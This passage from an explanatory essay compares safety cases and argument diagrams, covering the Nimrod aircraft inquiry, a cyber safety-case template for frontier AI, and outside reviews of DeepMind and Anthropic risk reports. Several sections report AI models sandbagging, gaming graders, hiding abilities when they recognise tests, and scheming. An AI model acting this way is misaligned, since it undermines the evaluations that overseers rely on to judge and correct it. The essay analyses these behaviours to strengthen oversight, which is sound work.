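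Researchers have also used these models to define honesty, deception and manipulation, according to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026). *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes CID analysis as purely descriptive. Its own method is to build an incentive into a personal AI assistant and then measure whether the assistant's behaviour changes. The paper notes that an incentive has no effect, however anyone describes it, if it never enters the calculation the assistant uses to choose what to do.

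## Argument diagrams, from the Nimrod aircraft to frontier AI

A causal influence diagram can show what an AI system might gain by causing harm, but a developer who wants to release the system also has to argue that the risk is acceptable. Engineers in other industries have made such arguments, called safety cases, for decades. Critics and supporters of safety cases both still cite the failure of the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

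### An aircraft everyone thought was safe

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry into the loss, and the government published his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a valve during the refuelling, run back along the fuselage and reached a pipe carrying very hot air. The valve and the pipe were both working as designed, according to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* from the regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Checking each part separately would therefore not have revealed the danger of having them so close together.

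The safety case was the best chance to notice. It took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of Haddon-Cave's report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. These are some of the statements in it about the area where the fire started:

| What the safety case's authors wrote | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
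| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines were starting | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places, and was missing from some parts |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | By 2006, the operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

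The last of these should have looked wrong to anyone who did the arithmetic. A leak a fortnight is 26 a year. At one leak per million hours, the fleet would have had to fly 26 million hours a year to have that many, which would take about 3,000 aircraft flying day and night. The people who maintained the aircraft knew about the leaks, but operators at the Nimrod's base hadn't heard of the safety case. Anyone who wanted to read all of it had to use one particular computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

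BAE Systems, the contractor that did most of the analysis, left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The risk of a fire at the hot-air pipe was in both groups, according to the summary of Haddon-Cave's report reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. When the company handed over the work, according to the same summary, it didn't disclose how much it had left unresolved. The summary blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this thought they were only documenting what they already knew.

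### What the charts had to do with it

Haddon-Cave did criticise diagrams. He considered it a common shortcoming of safety cases that outside consultants who knew little about an aircraft produced piles of paperwork about it, including outsized charts in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). He also worried that putting "the aircraft is acceptably safe" in a chart's top box encourages people to assume that conclusion and fill in the boxes below.

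But a chart didn't cause the errors in the table. Listing a fire suppression system that doesn't exist is as misleading in prose as in a diagram, and the Military Aviation Authority doesn't trace any of the specific errors to the notation. So the Nimrod is good evidence against writing a safety case for an aircraft you already believe is safe, but much weaker evidence against using diagrams in safety cases.

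Diagrams can make such errors harder to notice, though. Tim Kelly, who did much to develop GSN at the University of York, warned in 2008 that complex, colourful charts give authors and readers too much confidence. He also described how a chart can hide problems when its author writes the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and draws a line to the hazard log as evidence. On the Nimrod, a single circle could have represented the log without showing that 40% of the hazards were still open.

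### Setting out to show that a system is safe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, made a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias. She would rather engineers look for ways the system could cause harm.

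Haddon-Cave shared much of this worry but didn't want to abolish safety cases. He believed a competent one would have saved XV230. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) again criticised "paper safety" and prior assumptions of safety, and recalled recommending that safety cases be renamed "Risk Cases". The Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

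Kelly answered that a safety case needs a skilled opponent as well as a skilled author. The opponent challenges the argument, and the author has to revise it if it doesn't hold up. Supporters of safety cases for AI add that authors can write defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, into the case.

These replies show how a team could resist confirmation bias, but not that teams usually do. The Nimrod safety case also went through independent scrutiny, which missed the errors. Someone who expects a system to be safe may write only defeaters that are easy to answer. Researchers could test for confirmation bias by giving several teams the same flawed design, asking half to argue that it is safe and half to find out how it could fail, and counting the flaws each team reports.

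### One branch of a hacking argument

The template by Goemans and colleagues, the source of the five-box example near the start, shows what a safety case for AI might look like at full size. Its top claim about hacking is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if released. One branch runs down from there like this:

1. The system poses no unacceptable risk through conventional attacks, which use well-understood techniques that attackers already use.
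2. It can't raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting security holes in critical national infrastructure, such as the water supply.
3. It can't do so on a suite of test tasks about finding security holes.
4. It scored below the threshold when testers ran those tasks in a particular way, for example automatically but with a person able to give hints.
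5. The low score isn't due to underelicitation, meaning that the testers failed to bring out what the system can do.
6. In particular, the system wasn't sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose.

The non-expert in step 2 might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. Goemans and colleagues argue that developers should concentrate on the easiest ways to cause harm, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with anything harder.

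That is plausible if difficulty works the same way for everyone, but a system could be too unreliable to help a beginner and still save an expert a lot of time. The definition of "uplift" makes this easy to miss, because it covers only help that moves an attacker to a higher tier of skill. An expert who uses the system to attack a hundred targets instead of one stays in the same tier. Goemans and colleagues say future work should account for the number of attacks as well as their sophistication.

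At step 3, the tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the system has to break into a computer to find a hidden string of text. These are easy to mark, but the threshold depends on how well real non-experts and apprentices would do. Volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals. One of the template's defeaters is that testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks the system is bad at.

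The main evidence at the bottom of the branch comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the tasks done well. This should make it hard for a sandbagging system to keep hiding its ability. The defeaters are that the examples may be poor, that a government attacker may have better ones, and that a sudden jump in ability might let a system resist the training. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Experiments by Højmark and colleagues make that harder to assume, because a late version of o3 kept or broke its promises depending on what it believed the grader rewarded.

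The template's text names eight defeaters and leaves some unanswered, including both about novel attacks. That is fair in a template, but Goemans and colleagues say a complete safety case should explain how the developer deals with each one. In a finished case, an unanswered defeater would be much like one of the Nimrod's open hazards.

The template also has a gap near the top that no defeater covers. It divides attacks into conventional and novel, and treats it as logically true that these include every attack because they are opposites. But its glossary defines conventional attacks as using techniques that are well understood and currently observed, and novel attacks as using methods that are currently unknown. A technique that researchers have published but no criminal has yet used fits neither definition. The developer could fix this by defining novel attacks as all those that aren't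 conventional, but would then have to show that its plans for unknown attacks also work for known ones that nobody has tried.

### What replaced the claim of inability

Goemans and colleagues chose to argue from inability because it was the simplest and best understood argument, and the one most developers relied on in 2024. Its premise no longer holds for the strongest models. By late 2026, these models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a developer can't assume they will score below an apprentice.

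Developers of such models have to rely on the two other kinds of argument that Goemans and colleagues describe. One is control, meaning that safeguards around the system prevent it from causing the harm. The other is trustworthiness, meaning that the system could cause the harm but consistently won't. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* interprets work by OpenAI and Apollo Research as an implicit trustworthiness argument that a form of safety training can cut the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%.

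Much of the template still applies to a capable model, including the need to identify likely attackers and choose realistic tests. But instead of relying on a low score, the developer has to argue that attackers can't get around the safeguards or that monitoring will catch them in time. These arguments depend much more on where the model runs, because someone who downloads a capable model can remove its safeguards, while a model that can't hack is no more dangerous after it's downloaded.

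Sandbagging also matters more in an argument from trustworthiness, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would undermine the main evidence. Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging a minor issue for a safety case about misuse by people.

### Evidence without an argument

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York criticise how AI researchers have borrowed safety cases. One of their examples comes from this template. They object that the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two.

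The template's text supports them. Goemans and colleagues attach three kinds of evidence to this claim and name no argument that connects them to it:

- monitoring that would detect new kinds of attack
- a procedure for revising the safety case if one appears
- an emergency plan for taking the system offline

However, attaching evidence directly to a claim isn't always a mistake. The York paper's own example, a GSN diagram about weapons and deceptive AI, also attaches evidence directly to its lowest goals. If the claim is "the system scored below the threshold" and the evidence is the test report, a box explaining the connection would add little.

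The trouble with the claim about novel attacks is that it is too broad for its evidence. Monitoring and an emergency plan don't show that the system poses no risk. At best, they show that the developer would notice a new kind of attack and respond. The missing argument would have to say something like this:

1. **Claim:** novel attacks pose no unacceptable risk.
2. **Argument:** the risk is acceptable if the developer can detect and stop any new kind of attack before it does serious harm.
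3. **Side-claim:** serious harm takes longer to develop than detection and response.
4. **Evidence:** the monitoring, the revision procedure and the emergency plan.

Written this way, the side-claim is the weak point. One of the template's defeaters, that harm could happen faster than anyone can respond, directly contradicts it. The other defeater is that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. An emergency plan is also of little use once people have downloaded the model. So the York criticism is right about this claim. The omission breaches the notation and also hides the assumption a reviewer would most want to question.

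### Justification after development

The York researchers complain more broadly that safety cases for AI mostly justify a system after its developer has built it. In aerospace, by comparison, they say an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in testing. Kelly called a case written once the design is final an "apologetic safety case". If writing it uncovers a problem, a redesign may be too expensive, so its writers look for reasons why the problem is acceptable. Like a post hoc diagram in medicine, such a case comes too late to have guided the decisions it is used to justify.

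Feakins, Habli and Morgan propose an alternative that starts with a list of hazards and records what the developer did about each one and when. If the hazard is that a model could help someone make weapons, for example, the developer might filter the training data, then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then add further safeguards because that training is imperfect. Someone with the authority to do so would then have to accept the remaining risk.

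This criticism weakens arguments from inability less than the arguments that have replaced them. It hardly matters how a developer reached the result that its model can't find security holes, if the result is true. But when the model can find them and the developer says its safeguards will hold, a reviewer has good reason to ask when the developer designed those safeguards and against which attacks.

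The comparison with aircraft is also limited because AI developers often can't explain why a model has or lacks an ability, whereas engineers can explain why a wing will bear a load. A reviewer therefore learns less about the finished product from a record of careful decisions, and AI developers will probably have to rely on testing more than aircraft makers do. Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for decisions about release, but they also expect safety cases to help developers decide whether to start or continue training a more capable model, which would answer part of the criticism.

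### How doubts add up

Each claim in the template is either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that developers will have varying degrees of confidence. Small doubts add up quickly when an argument depends on every claim being true. If ten claims are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Claims needed | All true, if each is 95% likely | All true, if each is 99% likely |
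|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

Ten claims is a realistic number. Even with only one type of attacker, one suite of tasks and one way of running them, the template needs 11 claims that it doesn't break down further. They include the low score, the choice of tasks, the threshold, the absence of sandbagging, and three unsupported assumptions that the template's lists are complete. If the claims are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all 11 are true is about 57%. To be 95% confident in ten independent claims together, a developer would need to be about 99.5% confident in each.

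Real claims are rarely independent. A careless testing team, for example, might get several wrong at once. If errors tend to occur together, the chance that there are none is higher than it would be for independent claims with the same individual probabilities. Ten claims that are each 95% likely have between a 50% and a 95% chance of all being true, however they are related.

A 60% chance that the argument holds also doesn't mean a 40% chance that the system is dangerous, because the argument can fail while its conclusion is true. For example, the tasks may have been badly chosen, but the model can't hack anyway. If the system would be safe in nine out of ten cases where the argument fails, the overall chance that it is safe is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.9, or 96%. But the extra confidence comes from something outside the safety case, and a reviewer should ask what that is.

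Developers can also provide two separate lines of support for the same claim, so that only one has to hold. If each has a 20% chance of failing and the two are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 96%. If half of each line's 20% instead comes from a shared cause, such as a model that can recognise both tests, that chance falls to about 89%. An argument diagram looks the same in both cases because it doesn't show shared causes of failure.

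Goemans and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to claims and combining them, but they decline to put a number on acceptable risk at the top of the template because it would imply more precision than anyone has. The 95% calls for the same caution, since nobody measured it. A rough calculation is still useful for showing which claims matter most, and that a long chain of fairly confident claims may not support a confident conclusion.

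### Safety cases or risk reports

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025) that companies should put their effort into risk reports, which collect the evidence for and against serious risk, including incidents, broken commitments and what employees think. A risk report needn't include a conclusion about how large the risk is.

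Greenblatt says that writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers, because it puts them in the position of arguing that a model is safe. Leveson makes a similar criticism, but Greenblatt expects worse from AI companies because they probably wouldn't stop if their researchers failed to make a good case. The researchers would therefore be under pressure to produce one that made the company look good. The Nimrod's situation was similar, since the aircraft had been in service for decades when work on its safety case began.

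He also considers the best argument against his view, which is about who has to prove what. Suppose the evidence about a new model is too thin to show either that it is safe or that it is dangerous. If the company needs a safety case to go ahead, it has to stop. If everyone is waiting for compelling evidence of risk, the company can continue, and it has a reason not to look for that evidence.

Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but he doesn't expect a weak safety case to stop anyone. He also thinks a focus on safety cases would make employees less likely to look for evidence of risk. He would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, where others could criticise it.

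Buhl and colleagues base their defence of safety cases on the developer's duty to explain why an increasingly capable system is safe enough to use. They see a role for safety cases in both companies' own decisions and government regulation, but admit that it is still unclear what a safety case for frontier AI would look like. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*, add that writing and reviewing safety cases would help companies keep many of the safety commitments they made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Goemans and colleagues think that even an imperfect safety case makes reasoning more rigorous and exposes specific points of disagreement.

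The gap in the novel-attack claim illustrates that last benefit. The York researchers could object to a particular box because someone had drawn it, and evidence with no stated conclusion would have given them less to object to. But this helps only if critics can see the case, and it doesn't answer Greenblatt's point about what happens after they find a flaw. Whether a safety case is better than a risk report therefore depends a good deal on whether anyone can refuse a release. The burden-of-proof argument is strong where a regulator can refuse, but Greenblatt's concern about motivated arguments matters more where the company decides for itself.

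The York paper argues that the choice is partly a misunderstanding, because engineers in other industries are supposed to collect evidence about risks throughout development and build the safety case from it. Safety cases should be built this way, but the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case were supposed to do this too.

### Outside review of risk reports

Each company also writes its own risk reports, and Greenblatt acknowledges that it may still play down its problems. He therefore wants experts with no financial ties to the company to review each report, ask for missing information and comment publicly on the level of risk. The company could redact trade secrets and dangerous details, but the reviewers would say whether the redactions removed important evidence.

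Anthropic now publishes risk reports, the first of which was 104 pages long. A commentary on it, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, proposes adding a section called "Risks Not Considered", in which the company would explain why it left out each missing risk. Without that section, a reader can't tell whether the company judged a missing risk to be negligible or never thought about it, and a missing arrow in a diagram creates the same problem.

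An outside reviewer could ask the company directly. Greenblatt isn't sure outsiders would do much better than employees at companies with relatively strong safety teams. But he expects the best outside groups to have more expertise than most internal teams, and he thinks it is easier to criticise a company for shutting out a particular group than for how it staffs its own team.

Ideally, he would also have outsiders write the report, working inside the company with the same access as employees. This could backfire, because a company may share less evidence of risk internally if it expects that evidence to end up in an unflattering report.

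Greenblatt suggests companies could start with pilots in which they keep the right to stop a review from going further. Such a pilot would test the procedure, but a company is most likely to block the reviews that make it look worst, so the published ones would be a biased sample, like the volunteers in a health study. He also suggests a government could require the reports, which would cover companies that wouldn't volunteer.

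## What the cases share and where they differ

Outsiders have begun to examine AI safety arguments much as Tennant and colleagues examined causal diagrams. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. DeepMind argued that the model couldn't do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. To do so, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and some awareness of its own situation, and DeepMind used test results to argue that Gemini lacked at least one.

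The top claim in DeepMind's argument diagram is stronger and broader than the claims in the rest of the paper. The top box says the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", while the abstract calls it "almost certainly incapable" and the text is mostly about harm through scheming. The reviewers believe DeepMind chose the broader claim because it expected human oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming. The box also refers to "deployment Y". The reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to guide a release decision or only as exploratory research.

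The table compares this case with the earlier ones. "Documented" means someone has found the failure in real diagrams, "plausible" means indirect evidence points to it, and "untested" means people have warned of it but not measured it.

| Failure | Epidemiology | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Missing arrows or crowded boxes hide assumptions | Documented: authors cited evidence for any arrow in only 8 of 144 diagrams, and 25 had a super-node | Documented: a single "state" node hid a robot's chance to tamper with its reward, and "deployment Y" has no clear limits |
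| Someone draws or alters the diagram after the decision | Plausible: authors didn't say when they drew 46 of 72 diagrams | Plausible: it is unclear whether DeepMind's case guided a decision |
| The diagram doesn't match what people did | Documented: 39 of 72 diagrams | Plausible: DeepMind's diagram goes further than its text, but the reviewers had few details of how Google uses the model |
| Readers take the drawing for evidence | Untested | Untested |

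The AI column includes only a handful of cases, so it doesn't show how common any of these failures is. The Nimrod is a stronger example of the failures in the second and third rows, but its whole safety case failed, not a chart specifically.

The last row may be a bigger problem for AI safety than for epidemiology. In a later paper, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues write that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its authors understood the system. They think this is becoming less true because companies are in a hurry and AI can now produce documents that look coherent. They have devised tests of whether a decision-maker understands a case, but haven't tried them yet.

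### Shapes that data can't contradict

Missing arrows in a causal diagram imply independences between variables that can be tested against data, and NASA's bone fracture diagram failed six of its eight tests. An argument diagram implies no independences, so no dataset can be evidence against its structure. The advice to test implied independences therefore does not apply to safety cases, although it still applies to the solid arrows in a causal influence diagram.

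Evidence can still contradict a single claim. DeepMind's argument depends on the claim that humans under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and reviewers of DeepMind's case cited two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after releasing faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

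The reviewers defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties, so Knight Capital doesn't meet their threshold. CrowdStrike does, and one example is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. The CrowdStrike failure didn't require stealth, because the ordinary checks let a single bad change through.

Someone had to find this fault by reading the claim and thinking of a counterexample, which is hard if the claim is vague. Software could not have found it from the layout of the boxes. The lesson that authors should state their assumptions precisely therefore applies more strongly to argument diagrams, where careful reading is the only check on how the boxes fit together.

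### Arrows that engineers can remove

An epidemiologist who leaves out the arrow from a mother's diabetes to her child's schooling is guessing about biology. A randomised trial can remove the arrows into a treatment, but nobody can assign mothers to have diabetes. Engineers can sometimes design a system so that the causal link they leave out of the diagram doesn't exist. For example, hiding the counterfactual oracle's answer before anyone reads it cuts the path from the answer to the reward. Ellison and Rhoma urge researchers to be humble about how well they understand most real-world systems, but say that systems designed by people may be an exception.

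The lesson about missing arrows is weaker for the parts of a system that people built deliberately, because a reviewer can inspect whatever is supposed to block the path. It is as strong as in epidemiology for the connections inside a trained model, because nobody designed them.

A deliberate barrier can fail without anyone noticing. The AI company Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. A diagram based on that design would have shown no route around the filters, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), one existed for eleven months. A setting intended for internal use switched the filters off on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the unfiltered models, and they generated about 133 million exchanges.

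The same setting switched off the logging that would have revealed the problem. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse. But its February 2026 risk report hadn't considered these platforms, and it has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". An engineer can justify leaving an arrow out of a diagram better than an epidemiologist usually can, but only after checking the running system as well as the design.

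### Systems that respond to the test

An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a tumour doesn't grow more slowly because a researcher is measuring it. In the promise task, o3's honesty depended on how it expected to be graded. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers or users. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results.

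A model can also mistake the real world for a test. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar quotes the company's account of its Mythos 5 model. The model worked out that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose one in five models can do something dangerous. A test catches 95% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. A second test is equally accurate, and its errors are unrelated to the first one's. The table gives the chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed:

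| | Passed one test | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|
| No model recognises the tests | 1.3% | 0.07% |
| Half of the dangerous models recognise both tests and hide their ability | 12% | 12% |

In the second row, the models that wrongly passed the first test also pass the second, so passing another test gives no reassurance. Passing tests is therefore weaker support for a safety case than it would be for a diagram about a disease.

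The lesson about selection is stronger, however. A model's decision about when to show an ability can hide a danger, much as people's decisions about joining a study like UK Biobank can hide the harm of heavy drinking. A diagram of the evidence is incomplete if it leaves out whether the model could tell it was being tested. DeepMind's reviewers objected that the company offered no proof that Gemini hadn't underperformed on purpose. Proof is too much to expect from tests of behaviour, but the second row shows why the reviewers asked for it.

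### One decision instead of many studies

Epidemiologists rarely have to rely on one study. The evidence that smoking causes low birth weight came from several kinds of study, so a wrong diagram in one of them could do only limited damage. Epidemiologists have also had sixty years to work on the birth-weight paradox, which some still consider unresolved.

A company may decide only once whether to release a model, and it gains from releasing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pointed out that AI companies have little incentive to be honest about the risks, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026).

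An outside review can easily come too late to affect the decision. DeepMind meant its case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months. The six reviewers, who each worked about one day a week, took three months to assess it. They could have rejected it much sooner if they had been able to send it back and ask for what was missing.

METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with AI automating research. It published *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) on 8 May, when Claude Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for months. The reviewers agree with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but they consider the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. They were persuaded partly because there had been no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research since its release.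 Anthropic couldn't have had that evidence when it decided to release the model. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of the review, but didn't use it.

"Only once" is a slight exaggeration. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, and a later report can correct an earlier one, as happened with the contractor platforms, but by then people have already faced the risk. A company can also restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, though not one that people have downloaded.

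The lesson about post hoc diagrams applies more strongly to AI safety because a flawed argument for releasing a model may cause harm before anyone outside the company reads it. When a journal publishes a flawed study, by contrast, other researchers can run a better one before doctors change what they do. Combining studies with different weaknesses is still sound advice, but it is a weaker safeguard when most of the evidence comes from one company's tests of its own model.

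### Whether prose would hide the same faults

A defender of diagrams could object that diagrams don't cause these mistakes, since people also make them in prose, where they are harder to see. Deng and Du could count 39 mismatches between diagrams and analyses only because the researchers had published their diagrams.

Surveys of ordinary papers support this, showing that readers can often see what the researchers did but not what they assumed. In a random sample of 120 papers from psychiatry journals, only about 20% acknowledged that some confounding might remain, according to *Transparent and complete reporting of confounding in observational research*. *Statistical characteristics of analytical studies published in Peruvian medical journals* reports that 13.4% of articles gave criteria for choosing confounders. Among the 130 studies of causal questions in *Gaps in the usage and reporting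 of multiple imputation for incomplete data*, 82% identified what they adjusted for, but only 25% made their causal aim explicit.

A diagram can also lose information that the prose contains. Of the 19 surgical teams that Watson and colleagues reviewed, ten discussed unmeasured variables in their text, but only five drew any. DeepMind's box omits the "almost certainly" that appears in the abstract. Simplifying can also mislead readers, as when a small diagram with no false arrows led most of Daniel's advisers to recommend skipping television commercials.

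Critics can also find specific faults in an argument written in prose. Anthropic's argument about automated research relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who were asked whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR points out that the lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, which could mean 1% or 49%. Five employees initially chose a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up with them. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

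To criticise the report, though, METR had to pick out the main claims itself, because the text didn't mark them, and rate the support for each one. It also noticed that Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without giving an argument for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* identifies a similar gap in the hacking template, but that gap was visible in the drawing.

The objection is right that many of these faults start in the reasoning and that a diagram makes some of them easier to find. That is a reason to write out each assumption separately, but not always to draw it. A numbered list of claims and evidence would have saved METR much of the same work, and it has more room for qualifiers like "almost certainly".

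The case for drawing causal diagrams is stronger than the case for drawing argument diagrams, because causal diagrams come with rules that reveal things their authors didn't notice. The back-door test, for example, catches the most common mistake in the asthma quiz. Argument diagrams have no equivalent test, so they have less of an advantage over well-organised prose.

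## Norms for drawing and reviewing a safety diagram

Epidemiologists have published a lot of advice on drawing and reporting causal diagrams, much of which AI developers could use. But there is little evidence that such advice changes what people do, so norms for safety diagrams should produce something a reviewer can check.

### Epidemiology's own remedies

Tennant and colleagues ended their survey of 234 articles with eight recommendations:

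1. State the effect the study sets out to estimate before explaining how.
2. Make the diagram available to readers.
3. Include every relevant variable, measured or not.
4. Make all the arrows run the same way.
5. Assume an arrow between every two variables unless there is a good reason to leave it out.
6. State the adjustment set that follows from the diagram, including any variables the team couldn't measure.
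7. Report the estimate from that set, or from the nearest set the data allow, even if it isn't the main result.
8. Justify any other adjustment set and report its results separately.

Tennant and colleagues say that citing evidence for the arrows in a diagram is arguably unnecessary, because leaving an arrow out is the bigger assumption, but Deng and Du count uncited arrows as a weakness. A reviewer with limited time should probably start with the missing arrows, as Tennant and colleagues suggest. But an arrow that points the wrong way can make a confounder look like a mediator, so evidence about direction is worth citing too.

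These recommendations don't explain how to decide which arrows to draw. Ferguson, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)*, set out a method for this, and it is the protocol that Watson and colleagues later used to score 19 studies of surgery. It starts with a literature search. For each study, the reviewers draw the diagram that its analysis implies, with arrows from every variable the researchers adjusted for to both the exposure and the outcome. They then ask four questions about each arrow, in both directions:

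- Did the supposed cause come first?
- Is the effect plausible?
- Does any theory support it?
- Would the outcome differ if everyone had had a different value of the cause?

The reviewers delete an arrow if it fails on timing or plausibility, but not just because no theory supports it. They then combine the remaining arrows into one diagram and publish a log of their decisions.

Ferguson and colleagues demonstrate this with an invented study of whether parents' past drinking leads their adolescent children to drink. The study adjusted for the child's sex and use of other drugs, so both are initially treated as confounders. Applying the questions rules both out, because parents' drinking doesn't determine a child's sex, and a child's drug use comes after the parents' drinking, which makes it a possible mediator. After adding a real study with two more variables, Ferguson and colleagues conclude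 that none of the suggested variables confounds the relationship.

That conclusion also shows a weakness of the method. Neither study's list of variables includes the genes that parents and children share, an obvious candidate. Reviewers can add variables that the literature missed, but only if they think of them. Ferguson and colleagues also admit that the work is far from trivial. In *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research*, Poppe, Steen and colleagues (2024) found 11 sources of guidance on building diagrams, of which only this protocol explained how to search the literature. An AI developer would have much less literature to search.

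The 2025 guide by Feeney and colleagues relies more on discussion. A small group drafts the diagram, then more experts revise it until they agree. If they can't agree, the team keeps the rival diagrams and checks whether its results hold under each. The team includes the agreed version in a preregistration, a dated plan filed before the analysis. In the guide's worked example, on alcohol use disorder and death, the revision added smoking, friends' drinking and a possible unmeasured cause, such as family support. If that cause is real, adjusting for any set of measured variables would leave some bias, so the team would have to collect more data or estimate how large that bias could be.

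The newest remedy is TARGET, a 2025 reporting checklist for studies that use existing records to imitate a hypothetical randomised trial. Cashin, Hansford and colleagues describe it in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial*. They developed it by surveying 18 experts, holding a three-day meeting and trying out drafts on 108 people. Much of the 21-item checklist has two columns, one for the trial the researchers would have liked to run and one for what they did with the data they had. For example, the trial would have assigned patients to a drug at random, whereas the study might classify them by their first prescription.

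TARGET requires researchers to state their assumptions, justify their choice of variables, discuss how plausible the assumptions are, and say whether they registered a protocol. It strongly recommends a flow chart of participants, but no item requires a causal diagram. TARGET evidently treats a written statement of assumptions as sufficient. None of the projects on the EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs* concerns causal diagrams.

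### Whether guidelines change what people do

PLOS Medicine endorsed the TARGET checklist in October 2025 and now asks researchers to follow it when reporting observational studies that emulate a target trial (Lumbard, 2025, *Raising the bar for causal inference*). *Improving reporting of observational studies of interventions* identifies the usual likely obstacles, including researchers who haven't heard of the checklist or don't see what they would gain from it.

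CONSORT, a reporting guideline for clinical trials, was first published in 1996. According to *Eligible Infants Included in Neonatal Clinical Trials and Reasons for Noninclusion*, several reviews have found better reporting where journals or authors adopted it. The association may not be causal, because careful journals may be quicker to adopt guidelines. Reporting also remains incomplete. Of the articles on newborn trials that the paper covered, 76.6% had a participant flow chart, and only 55.0% gave all the numbers needed to follow who took part and why others didn't.

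ARRIVE, the 2010 guidelines for animal experiments, has a worse record. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* found that journals' support for the guidelines didn't improve reporting in papers on animal welfare, pain relief and anaesthesia. The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*. According to *Quality of Reporting in Preclinical Urethral Tissue Engineering Studies*, the trial found that requiring authors to complete an ARRIVE checklist at submission didn't make them follow the guidelines more closely.

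*Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* suggests one reason. It examined 250 publications from 2018. Eighteen reported following ARRIVE, but none came close to following it fully. Only three included a completed checklist, and the checklists didn't match the papers. Authors had marked important information about the animals' health and welfare as "not relevant" or left it out.

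The same paper cites evidence that a compulsory checklist at ten Nature journals improved reporting compared with other journals. But the paper on urethral tissue engineering cites a study in which a stricter policy at the same publisher did little to improve overall compliance. Both findings could be true if authors reported more items than before but still rarely reported all of them.

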